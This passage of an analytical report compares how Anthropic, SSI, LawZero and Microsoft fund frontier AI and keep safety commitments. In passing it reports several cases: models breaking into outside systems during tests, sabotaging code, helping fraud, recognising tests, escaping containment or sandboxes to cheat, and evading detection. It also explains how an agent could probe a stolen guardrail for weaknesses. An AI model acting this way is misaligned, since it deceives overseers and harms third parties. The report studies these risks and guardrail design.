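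Each founder held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their motive to protect the share price but doesn't remove it, because a founder who cares about those charities also wants the shares to be worth more.

This structure has obvious gaps, but outsiders can at least work out who would have to agree to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, which they can't do for Sutskever at SSI.

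### From $1 billion to $68 billion

At the start of 2025, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion. The figures it has released since show some of the fastest growth of any company.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Loss of more than $8 billion |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | Adjusted profit of $1.6 billion |
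| July to September 2026 | About $17 billion | Adjusted profit of about 11% of revenue |

Revenue in the third quarter was 47 per cent higher than in the second, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, and equivalent to about $68 billion a year. The half-year total implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second, so growth slowed sharply in the summer. In Zvi's account, users disliked several of Anthropic's models during that period, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them.

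Anthropic also reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that was an accounting charge. Some investors had bought notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became worth more, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid no cash.

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used only about $9.4 billion of its investors' money since 2021. It trained a series of frontier models for a net cost not much higher than SSI has probably raised, because customers paid for most of the rest. Investors still had to fund it for years. In 2025 it spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity, well above its revenue, but investors could see that sales were growing.

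The money has kept Anthropic at the frontier. When it went public, its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, led GPT-6.2 Astra by three points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon by four on an index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Zvi reports that Fable and Astra were level on another broad measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Selling products has also committed Anthropic to large payments. It owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of those contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi quotes. Spread evenly, that would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year, close to the company's current annualised revenue. Zvi puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

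Anthropic's customers have made fewer commitments than it has. Two of them provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of the largest have no long-term contract. Anthropic told investors in a filing that new models drive customers' use of its services and therefore its revenue. If it released nothing for a year, it would still have to pay for computers, but its customers could leave. SSI's founders wanted to avoid this pressure.

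### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it was the first safety framework of its kind, and other leading developers soon wrote their own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarises the policy as a public commitment not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

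The policy worked through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that a model needs once it reaches a certain capability. If testers found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need filters to block such requests and better protection against theft of the model. If these weren't ready, it would have to stop until they were. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund and published by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

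In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices build biological weapons, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The policy affected a real launch, which counts in its favour.

The same launch revealed that Anthropic had already dropped a promise. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, before it reached ASL-3, and to specify tests that would give early warning of ASL-4. By May 2025 it had set capability thresholds for ASL-4 but had not specified the detailed tests. When Obsolete asked why, Anthropic called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. The change appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy, but Anthropic's main list of versions didn't mention it explicitly.

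The larger change came on 24 February 2026 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic replaced the fixed rule with recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of its own goals, and published risk reports with some external review. It revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

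One goal from the roadmap shows how the old pledge differs from what replaced it. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In February it set a goal to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders combined. It reached the goal on 6 October, by its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The work is useful and the deadline was clear, but the goal's wording would not have stopped Anthropic from training another model if it had missed the deadline.

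Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would help nobody. His reasoning follows from the founding argument. If a careful lab does good mainly by being at the frontier, then losing that position through a pause also ends most of its influence, and customers buy a similar model from a less careful company. The pledge was therefore in tension with the plan from the start. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

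Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* suggests that money was the real reason. Soon after the change, Anthropic raised funds at a higher valuation than OpenAI's, filed to go public, and then warned that AI might be becoming too dangerous to keep building. The sequence is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove the motive, because fiercer competition would have increased both Anthropic's need for money and what it stood to lose by pausing.

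A better objection, which doesn't depend on motives, is that the new policy lets Anthropic carry on when developers are neck and neck, which is when they are most tempted to skip safety work. Suppose three labs each promise to pause only if they have a clear lead. If they are level, none pauses, even if all three believe their models are dangerous. An unconditional pledge by one lab might not have stopped the others either, but it would have given them a commitment to match.

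### A danger threshold in the business plan

In early November 2026, about two weeks before the listing, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus. The company said it might "imminently" meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to Zvi. In other words, its models might soon speed up development dramatically by helping to build their successors.

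UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's warning that, if its models crossed that threshold, progress could outrun its ability to develop and test safeguards. Anthropic had not found that any current model had crossed it, but was still evaluating the data. It admitted that it had sometimes been slow to recognise a significant acceleration and might be slow again. It didn't expect that Claude could safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it was considering a policy change to keep people in control. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

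This threshold is harder for Anthropic to respect than the one for biological weapons. Almost no customer wants help with a weapon, so Anthropic loses little business by blocking such requests. But Anthropic itself is trying to speed up AI research, a capability that its safety policy treats as a danger sign. Zvi reads "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan in the prospectus, where Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

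Opinions differ on how frank the prospectus is. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic spent about 80 of the 261 main pages on risks, nearly twice as many as on describing its business, and told investors that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. Zvi complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. The number of pages is weak evidence of concern, since companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning about accelerated progress is more informative because it is specific and Anthropic added it just before offering shares to the public.

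### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

Anthropic stopped some of its work in 2026 despite the weaker pledge. In August, after its models broke into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. It described both measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

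Anthropic's behaviour in September was less convincing. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, for which existing safeguards would be inadequate. That explanation is consistent, but it meant the slowdown didn't apply to anything Anthropic was ready to sell.

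The measures Amodei announced on 30 November went further. Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause in releases was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

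Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company used the time to move dozens of technical employees to safety and security and begin moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also built restricted computing clusters where its most sensitive models would be harder to steal. Amodei pointed out that six weeks is a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

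Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. An example with invented numbers shows how little this slows research. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model every ten weeks, and research goes twice as fast with the newest model as with people alone, and 1.8 times as fast with the previous one. Without the wait, ten weeks of research yield as much progress as people alone would make in 20 weeks. With the wait, researchers use the older model for the first two weeks, and the total falls to 19.6 weeks, a loss of 2 per cent.

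The main benefit is that staff have two weeks to look for faults in a model before it helps to build its successor. That may be enough time to find some faults but not others. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. The company presumably fears falling behind if it alone waits longer, which is also why it dropped the pledge to pause.

Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had caused the delay to pre-training. The revised policy doesn't seem to have required the delay either, since three points on one index and a tie on another hardly amount to a significant lead. The drawback of a voluntary pause is that Anthropic also decides when to end it, and nobody outside the company knows what result would keep it from training in January.

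Investors, at least, didn't punish Anthropic for the announcement. Its shares were up about 8 per cent, at $98.85, on the morning of 30 November, after dipping below $83 the week before. One morning's trading proves little, and Anthropic had just raised more than $107 billion. A company that was short of cash or about to lose its largest customers would find a pause much harder to afford.

### Which parts of the founding argument held up?

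The financial argument for selling products has held up best. Anthropic's sales now cover its running costs, by its own adjusted figures, and its models compete for first place. SSI may show that a lab can reach that level without customers, but it hasn't yet.

The claim that safety research needs frontier models has good but incomplete support. In controlled tests, Anthropic's researchers found that increasingly autonomous models sabotaged code and helped with fraud, according to Hindustan Times. The researchers could hardly have studied this in models too weak to work alone. But access to frontier models hasn't been enough, as Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that a model may realise it is being tested, which severely limits what the tests can show.

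Access to frontier models also doesn't guarantee that researchers get enough compute to study them. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of Anthropic's AI research compute went to safety work, well below the 20 per cent that OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and Anthropic's depends on what it counts as safety. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is resource-intensive and has unclear returns, as one would expect from a commercial company.

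Anthropic seems to tolerate dissent better than OpenAI did in 2024. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026, wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent, Dagens PS reports. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected that some of these warnings were marketing ahead of the stock-market listings. Marketing would be a strange motive for Coxon, who had just quit, but the question is fairer when a company sells shares while warning about its product.

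The evidence is most mixed on whether a careful leader raises other developers' standards. Others adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published one, but a framework does little harm to a company's business as long as it never stops a launch. An unconditional promise to pause could make a company lose its place in the market. Anthropic kept that promise in its policy for almost two and a half years, then dropped it because its competitors were continuing development.

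## Can a non-profit or a large company pursue the same aim?

SSI depends on investors' money, and Anthropic needs both investors and customers. A non-profit such as LawZero can rely on donors who expect no return, and a large company such as Microsoft can fund a superintelligence team with revenue from its other products. Both LawZero and Microsoft's team want to leave out part of what makes a superintelligence dangerous. LawZero would build a system without goals, while Microsoft says it will limit how independently its systems act.

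### LawZero's money and people

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that it started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. Its backers included the AI safety organisation Future of Life Institute, Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional essay from November 2026, puts the launch funding at $40 million. Both figures may be right if one is in US dollars and the other in Canadian.

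The Gates Foundation also supports LawZero, as Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, LawZero announced in January 2026 a board of directors that includes Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

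LawZero has no shareholders who could demand a product or a sale. But if it tries to train a frontier model, it may, like OpenAI, need more money than donors will give. Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks reproduced by TRT World, that he wants to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to fund a full-size version.

### A predictor without goals

LawZero calls its design Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and it could act only by answering questions with probabilities.

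The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. If all the fish in a river have died, for example, the world model proposes theories such as a chemical spill, a heatwave or a disease, and gives more weight to theories that are simple and explain the data well. The inference machine then answers questions such as "Is the water safe to drink?" by taking a weighted average of the answers the theories imply.

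Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue text as people would and so may pick up their habit of lying when it suits them. Scientist AI could learn a lot about lying without picking up the habit, because it would separate what people write from whether it is true. If a factory owner writes that there was no spill, it would record only that the owner wrote this. It would consider separately whether there was a spill, with the owner's wish to avoid a fine as one possible explanation for the denial.

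### Checking an agent's action

Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own. A guardrail is a separate system that checks an agent's actions and can block them before the agent carries them out.

For example, suppose a water company has told an agent never to put the supply at risk, and the agent proposes installing a software update on the pumps overnight. The guardrail first interprets the instruction. "At risk" could refer only to contamination or also to a loss of supply. Both readings are plausible, so the guardrail counts a loss of supply as harm. It then estimates the risk under several theories. The numbers in this example are invented.

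| Theory | Weight | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The update is sound | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The update conflicts with older pumps | 8% | 5% | 0.40% |
| Somebody has tampered with the update | 2% | 60% | 1.20% |

The total risk is 1.69 per cent. If the company's threshold is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the update and an engineer can review it in the morning. A system that used only the most likely theory would have estimated the risk at 0.1 per cent and let the update through.

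In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out a more cautious rule. The guardrail finds the theory that contributes most to the risk and uses only that theory's estimate. In the example, that theory is tampering, so the estimate is 60 per cent. They proved that the true risk is no higher than this estimate once the system has enough data, provided that the true theory is among those it considers and the observations are independent samples from the same source. They also studied observations that aren't independent. Because the rule is so cautious, the guardrail would block many sound updates.

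Blocking an update can also be dangerous, for instance if the update fixes a flaw that hackers are using. LawZero's 2026 version of the guardrail therefore compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds from not acting. If leaving the pumps alone carried a risk of 0.2 per cent, the update would make the odds of harm about 8.6 times as high. If leaving them alone carried a risk of 1.5 per cent, the update would raise the odds by only 13 per cent, and a guardrail with a sensible threshold would probably allow it.

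### Could the predictor become an agent?

A user can easily turn a good predictor into an agent by asking what somebody who wanted to take over a company would do next, having a simple program carry out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2025. They recommend having a second copy of Scientist AI screen the questions and answers, securing the system against theft, and passing laws against misuse. They say technical measures alone won't be enough, and I agree, because a thief with a copy of the predictor could leave out the screening.

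LawZero would still allow some agents. If a system has to search the web or use tools, LawZero would put that ability into separate code that people can read, with the predictor as a check on it.

The predictor might also become an agent by accident. Its answers affect the world because people act on them. If it predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but a prediction that the bank will survive may also come true. A predictor with hidden goals could choose whichever answer served those goals.

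Bengio's team has several replies to this. Users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which removes the choice. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, so it would have difficulty following a long plan. Finally, the system gives shorter theories more initial weight, and a theory that includes a hidden agenda has to be longer. Each extra bit of description halves that weight, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start.

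The first reply has a practical drawback. A regulator who asks whether a bank will fail if nobody sees the forecast gets an honest answer about a world in which the regulator doesn't act on the forecast. That is useful, but the regulator also needs to know what will happen after it is published.

The team's latest result, from July 2026, concerns accidental agency. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a training process that never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. They then prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

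chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups whose members score equally well in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made such predictors 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

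Nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real system. The team argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, and few predictors would do that by chance. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards this pattern. Both arguments are reasonable, but the formula gives no protection if either is wrong. For example, with the same *R* and a *C* of one billion, the limit is 100 per cent.

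The proof also assumes a method for separating facts from claims in the training data. The paper lists what this method must achieve but doesn't provide it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of a dangerous system as extremely small "under clearly stated conditions". That is accurate, but meeting those conditions is much of the remaining work.

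### Could it keep up with the agents?

Bengio says a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. Otherwise the agent might propose something whose danger the guardrail can't understand. But LawZero reportedly started with $30 million, and Anthropic spent more than 240 times that on computing capacity in 2025.

In September 2026, Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and worked together towards goals nobody had given them. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

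Bengio's reply is to work on a quick version and a full version at the same time. For the quick version, LawZero would further train an existing language model to estimate risks and explain its estimates. This saves most of the cost, but it brings back the problem that Scientist AI is meant to solve, because the model has already learned to imitate people. The full version would learn from scratch, and nobody has yet tried the underlying methods at close to the size of a frontier model.

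He also disputes that agents are needed for the most valuable work. Scientist AI could suggest the experiment that would best separate two competing theories, and people could carry it out. This might work well in medicine, where trials take years anyway. In software, an agent can run a thousand experiments while a person sets up one, so a company that relied on a predictor would probably fall behind. According to Infobae, Bengio acknowledges that most leading labs still prefer agents for the prospect of quick profits and lower costs.

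A non-profit can't easily change those incentives, but it can compete for people. In October 2026 Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

### Would it be right when it matters?

A guardrail can average only the theories it includes. If the water company's guardrail had left out tampering, the other two theories would share all the weight, the estimated risk would fall to 0.5 per cent, and the guardrail would approve the update. New dangers are the hardest to predict because there is little data about them.

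Bengio's team accepts that no system could consider every possible theory. They would give Scientist AI all the theories scientists have proposed, so that it would at least not miss a danger people already know about. The system would also estimate its own errors, use a stricter threshold when it was unsure, and refuse to answer when the uncertainty was too great. More computing power would make its estimates more accurate. These measures help when the system detects its own uncertainty, but they do little when it is confident because it never considered the right theory.

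A clever agent makes this worse because it can look for the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent. It would almost certainly block any single harmful plan, but an agent that could test 10,000 of them on a stolen copy of the guardrail would have about a 63 per cent chance of finding one that worked. The team proposes extra checks while the guardrail is running to catch such attacks, but says more research is needed on agents that hide their goals.

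The 2026 proof covers predictors that are dangerous because of a hidden goal, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For a water company, either problem could cause the same damage.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft announced its superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division and a co-founder of DeepMind. An agreement with OpenAI had restricted Microsoft's own work on superintelligence until the two companies revised it the month before.

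Suleyman calls the goal "humanist superintelligence". He wants systems that solve concrete problems in one field, such as medicine or clean energy, and rejects general systems with open-ended independence. He describes an AI that improves itself, sets its own objectives and operates outside human control as "the anti-goal", according to NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026).

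Suleyman also thinks the industry has its priorities in the wrong order. He argues that containment, which means limiting what an AI system can do, has to come before alignment. An agent with no access to the company's bank account is contained in that respect, whereas an aligned agent could have access and wouldn't steal. He says alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely". Bengio's guardrail would be one way to enforce containment, but containment can fail too, as it did when OpenAI's model got out of its sandbox.

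His best example of a system limited to one field is a Microsoft medical AI that solved 85 per cent of a set of complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors solved about 20 per cent. A system that outperforms people only at diagnosis is not a superintelligence in this report's sense. If Microsoft built only such systems, its aim would be different from SSI's and probably safer.

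Microsoft's releases don't fit the promise very neatly. TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build “humanist superintelligence”* (2026) reports that the company presented seven models at its 2026 Build conference, mostly for images, speech and transcription. They included MAI-Code-1, which writes software, and MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model. Neither is obviously dangerous, but reasoning is useful in almost every field, and better coding models can help build better AI. Microsoft also made its Discovery platform generally available. The platform's agents generate and test scientific hypotheses in a continuous loop, the kind of work Bengio would leave to a predictor and human researchers.

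Suleyman said at Build that Microsoft's AI should serve people and "not replace them". Earlier in the year he predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026). These statements don't necessarily conflict, since predicting automation doesn't mean planning it, and automating a task doesn't always eliminate a job. But Microsoft sells software to the offices whose work he expects AI to automate.

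By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he is building the company's own frontier models, adapting them to particular industries, and working towards what he calls a long-term mission of self-sufficiency. Adapting models to industries fits Suleyman's original idea, but self-sufficiency is a commercial goal that gives Microsoft a reason to match whatever general models it would otherwise buy.

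Suleyman was still Microsoft's AI chief in September, when he publicly criticised Anthropic. He said AIs are not conscious and that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). He disagrees even more sharply with Sutskever, who expects a superintelligence to be sentient.

### What a public company does to those promises

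Microsoft's size gives the team one advantage. Unlike SSI, the company already makes large profits from office software and cloud computing, so it could withhold a dangerous model without risking bankruptcy.

The disadvantage is that Suleyman doesn't have the final say. Suppose his team's coding agent works best with fewer restrictions, and Microsoft's customers are moving to a competitor whose agent has fewer still. Suleyman could recommend keeping the restrictions, but Microsoft's chief executive and board could overrule him, and they answer to shareholders who mostly invested in Microsoft as a software company. He set out his limits in essays, posts and interviews, so a successor could drop them without changing the company's charter or asking anyone outside the company.

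Being overruled could also make the team safer. If Suleyman or Farhadi became reckless, someone above them could stop the work to protect a profitable company.

| | SSI | Anthropic | LawZero | Microsoft's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Probably an ordinary private corporation | Listed public benefit corporation | Non-profit | Part of an ordinary listed corporation |
| Source of money | Investors | Customers and investors | Donors | Microsoft's other businesses |
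| Product | None | Claude models | None; first ones planned for 2027 | MAI models |
| Publication | Almost nothing about its research | Safety policy, risk reports, research and company accounts | Research papers, including proofs and their assumptions | Product announcements and essays; accounts for Microsoft as a whole |
| Who can overrule the leaders | Not publicly known | The board, most of which a trust elects; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | The board, which includes Bengio | Microsoft's chief executive and board |

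## Can a safety-first lab keep pace with its competitors?

SSI, LawZero and Microsoft's superintelligence team have different ideas of a safe system, but none will protect anybody if another company builds an unsafe superintelligence first. Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier in September 2026, and he expected other companies to struggle to catch up. SSI hopes to catch up to the two leaders despite having a small fraction of their money.

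### What SSI's money buys

SSI has probably raised between $7 billion and $8 billion. The higher figure now looks more likely, because *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*, in Verdict, cites Bloomberg's figure of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment, and Singh cites a total of $8 billion from The Economist. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 alone. Its cloud contracts now commit it to roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so all the money SSI has raised would cover about six to nine weeks of those payments.

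Developers usually measure large data centres by the electricity they can draw. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. At that price, $5 billion buys 83 to 100 megawatts, and newer systems may well cost more. SSI could get more capacity by renting, but only for a while. If a $50 billion data centre lasts five years, it costs $10 billion a year before electricity and the owner's profit. At that rate, SSI would spend the whole $5 billion renting at most half a gigawatt for one year.

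NVIDIA promised SSI a tenfold increase in compute, but how much SSI will end up with is unclear because its starting point is unknown. If SSI had 10 megawatts before the deal, it will have 100, which is about what $5 billion buys. If it had 100, it will have a gigawatt. Its competitors are also expanding. If they double their compute in the year that SSI needs to increase its own tenfold, SSI's compute relative to theirs will grow only fivefold.

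A lab's fundraising can be a poor guide to its compute. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, Singh reports. In March 2026 it made its own deal with NVIDIA to deploy at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, with a planned start in early 2027. At Huang's price, one gigawatt costs 25 to 30 times the $2 billion. NVIDIA also invested an undisclosed sum, but the lab presumably has to rent or borrow most of the capacity, and SSI may be able to do the same.

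| | SSI | Thinking Machines Lab | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | $7–8 billion by July 2026 | $2 billion, plus an undisclosed investment from Nvidia | $141.1 billion by June 2026 |
| Compute | Ten times an undisclosed amount, within a year of July 2026 | At least one gigawatt, from early 2027 | $7.3 billion spent in 2025; about $450 billion committed over seven to ten years |
| Revenue | None | Undisclosed | About $17 billion from July to September 2026 |
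| Models | None released | First one in July 2026 | Claude models |

Thinking Machines wants to build AI that extends people's will and judgement, and it already sells Tinker, a service for customising models, so it isn't a dedicated lab. In July 2026 it released its first model trained on Nvidia hardware, according to 卜 in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃*. Two months later, Alberto still described the frontier as consisting of two companies. A famous founder and Nvidia's support can evidently get a newcomer a lot of compute, but they haven't yet brought one to the frontier.

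Both labs also depend on Nvidia's goodwill. Huang had said he was excited to see what SSI would discover, but he resigned in November 2026, Zvi reports. His successor may have other priorities.

### Sutskever's answer to the spending gap

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever argued that the gap is smaller than it looks from the totals. His competitors use much of their compute to serve customers, and they pay for sales staff and engineers who work on product features. SSI can spend nearly everything on research. He added that a lab doesn't need the largest computer in the world to find out whether a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that made him well known in 2012, was trained on two graphics processors.

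Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check of the first claim. In 2025 it earned nearly $4.6 billion and spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity. If its customers paid at least what it cost to serve them, then at least $2.7 billion of that spending went to training and research. SSI had raised a little over $3 billion in total by the end of that year, and presumably hadn't spent all of it. So Anthropic probably had more research compute than SSI in 2025, but perhaps only a few times more, which is roughly what Sutskever claimed.

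That estimate would be too high if Anthropic served some customers at a loss, and it may be doing so now. Zvi quotes a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly subscription can buy up to $11,726 worth of Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. But those prices are higher than Anthropic's costs, and few subscribers use their full allowance.

The argument gets weaker as the leaders grow. If Anthropic uses only a tenth of its committed cloud capacity for research, it will spend $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion a year on it. Nvidia reportedly gave SSI about that much once. The compute that serves customers also supports research, because it earns the money for the next round of chips, and a company can move some of that compute to research if it is willing to turn customers away.

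Sutskever's second claim is that ideas now matter more than scale, a change for an early advocate of scaling. OpenAI's latest releases offer some support for this. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, by 5.2 per cent on a test called Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a per cent of Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of Astra's cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports both comparisons. A company that can do the same work for a third of the cost has in effect tripled its computing power, at least for that kind of work.

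However, these improvements came from OpenAI, which has far more compute for experiments than SSI. A small lab has an advantage if good ideas are rare and take little compute to test. But if there are many plausible ideas, and most of them work in a small model but fail in a large one, the company that can run the most large experiments finds the good ones first. Sutskever's deal with Nvidia suggests that SSI has reached the stage where testing its ideas takes a lot of compute.

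### When the leaders' models do the research

A lab without a frontier model also lacks a research tool that its competitors have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation. Consistent with this, METR found that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast with AI's help. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the company thinks the model can speed up AI development.

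Suppose SSI is 12 months of unaided research behind a leader whose own models double its pace. If SSI works unaided for a year, it makes 12 months of progress while the leader makes 24, so the gap grows to 24 months. But SSI can rent a competitor's model. Anybody can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens. If the rented model raises SSI's pace to 1.5 times the unaided pace, the gap after a year is 18 months.

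But to get that help, SSI's researchers would have to send their ideas to a competitor's servers. SSI is secretive enough to make job candidates put their phones in a Faraday cage, so it probably wouldn't want to do that. It could run an open model on its own machines instead, but the best open models are weaker. The leading labs also use their newest models internally before releasing them.

The leaders' acceleration matters less if Sutskever is right that current methods will stall. A model trained on today's research is probably most useful for improving today's methods, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be making ever faster progress with methods that will stall before superintelligence. SSI's bet makes sense only if that view, or something close to it, is correct. Nothing in the results of 2026 looks like a stall, but Sutskever predicted that existing methods would keep improving for some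 time first.

### What does safety cost?

The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes from making a system safe. Suppose a company can train a coding agent in ten weeks. Safety tests add two weeks, and a monitor that checks every action makes the finished agent 10 per cent slower. Both also use compute. A competitor that skips the tests and the monitor can launch first with a faster agent.

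OpenAI made a safety tradeoff of this kind in the autumn of 2026, when it stopped training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. This prevents agents from breaking into other people's websites during training, but presumably also makes it harder to teach them to use real websites.

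Some safety work pays for itself because customers want the result. OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what the user had authorised or at telling the user what it had done. A business that uses an AI agent to tidy its accounts cares about both. But customers won't notice if a model behaves well in testing because it has recognised the test, so they won't pay to have that problem fixed.

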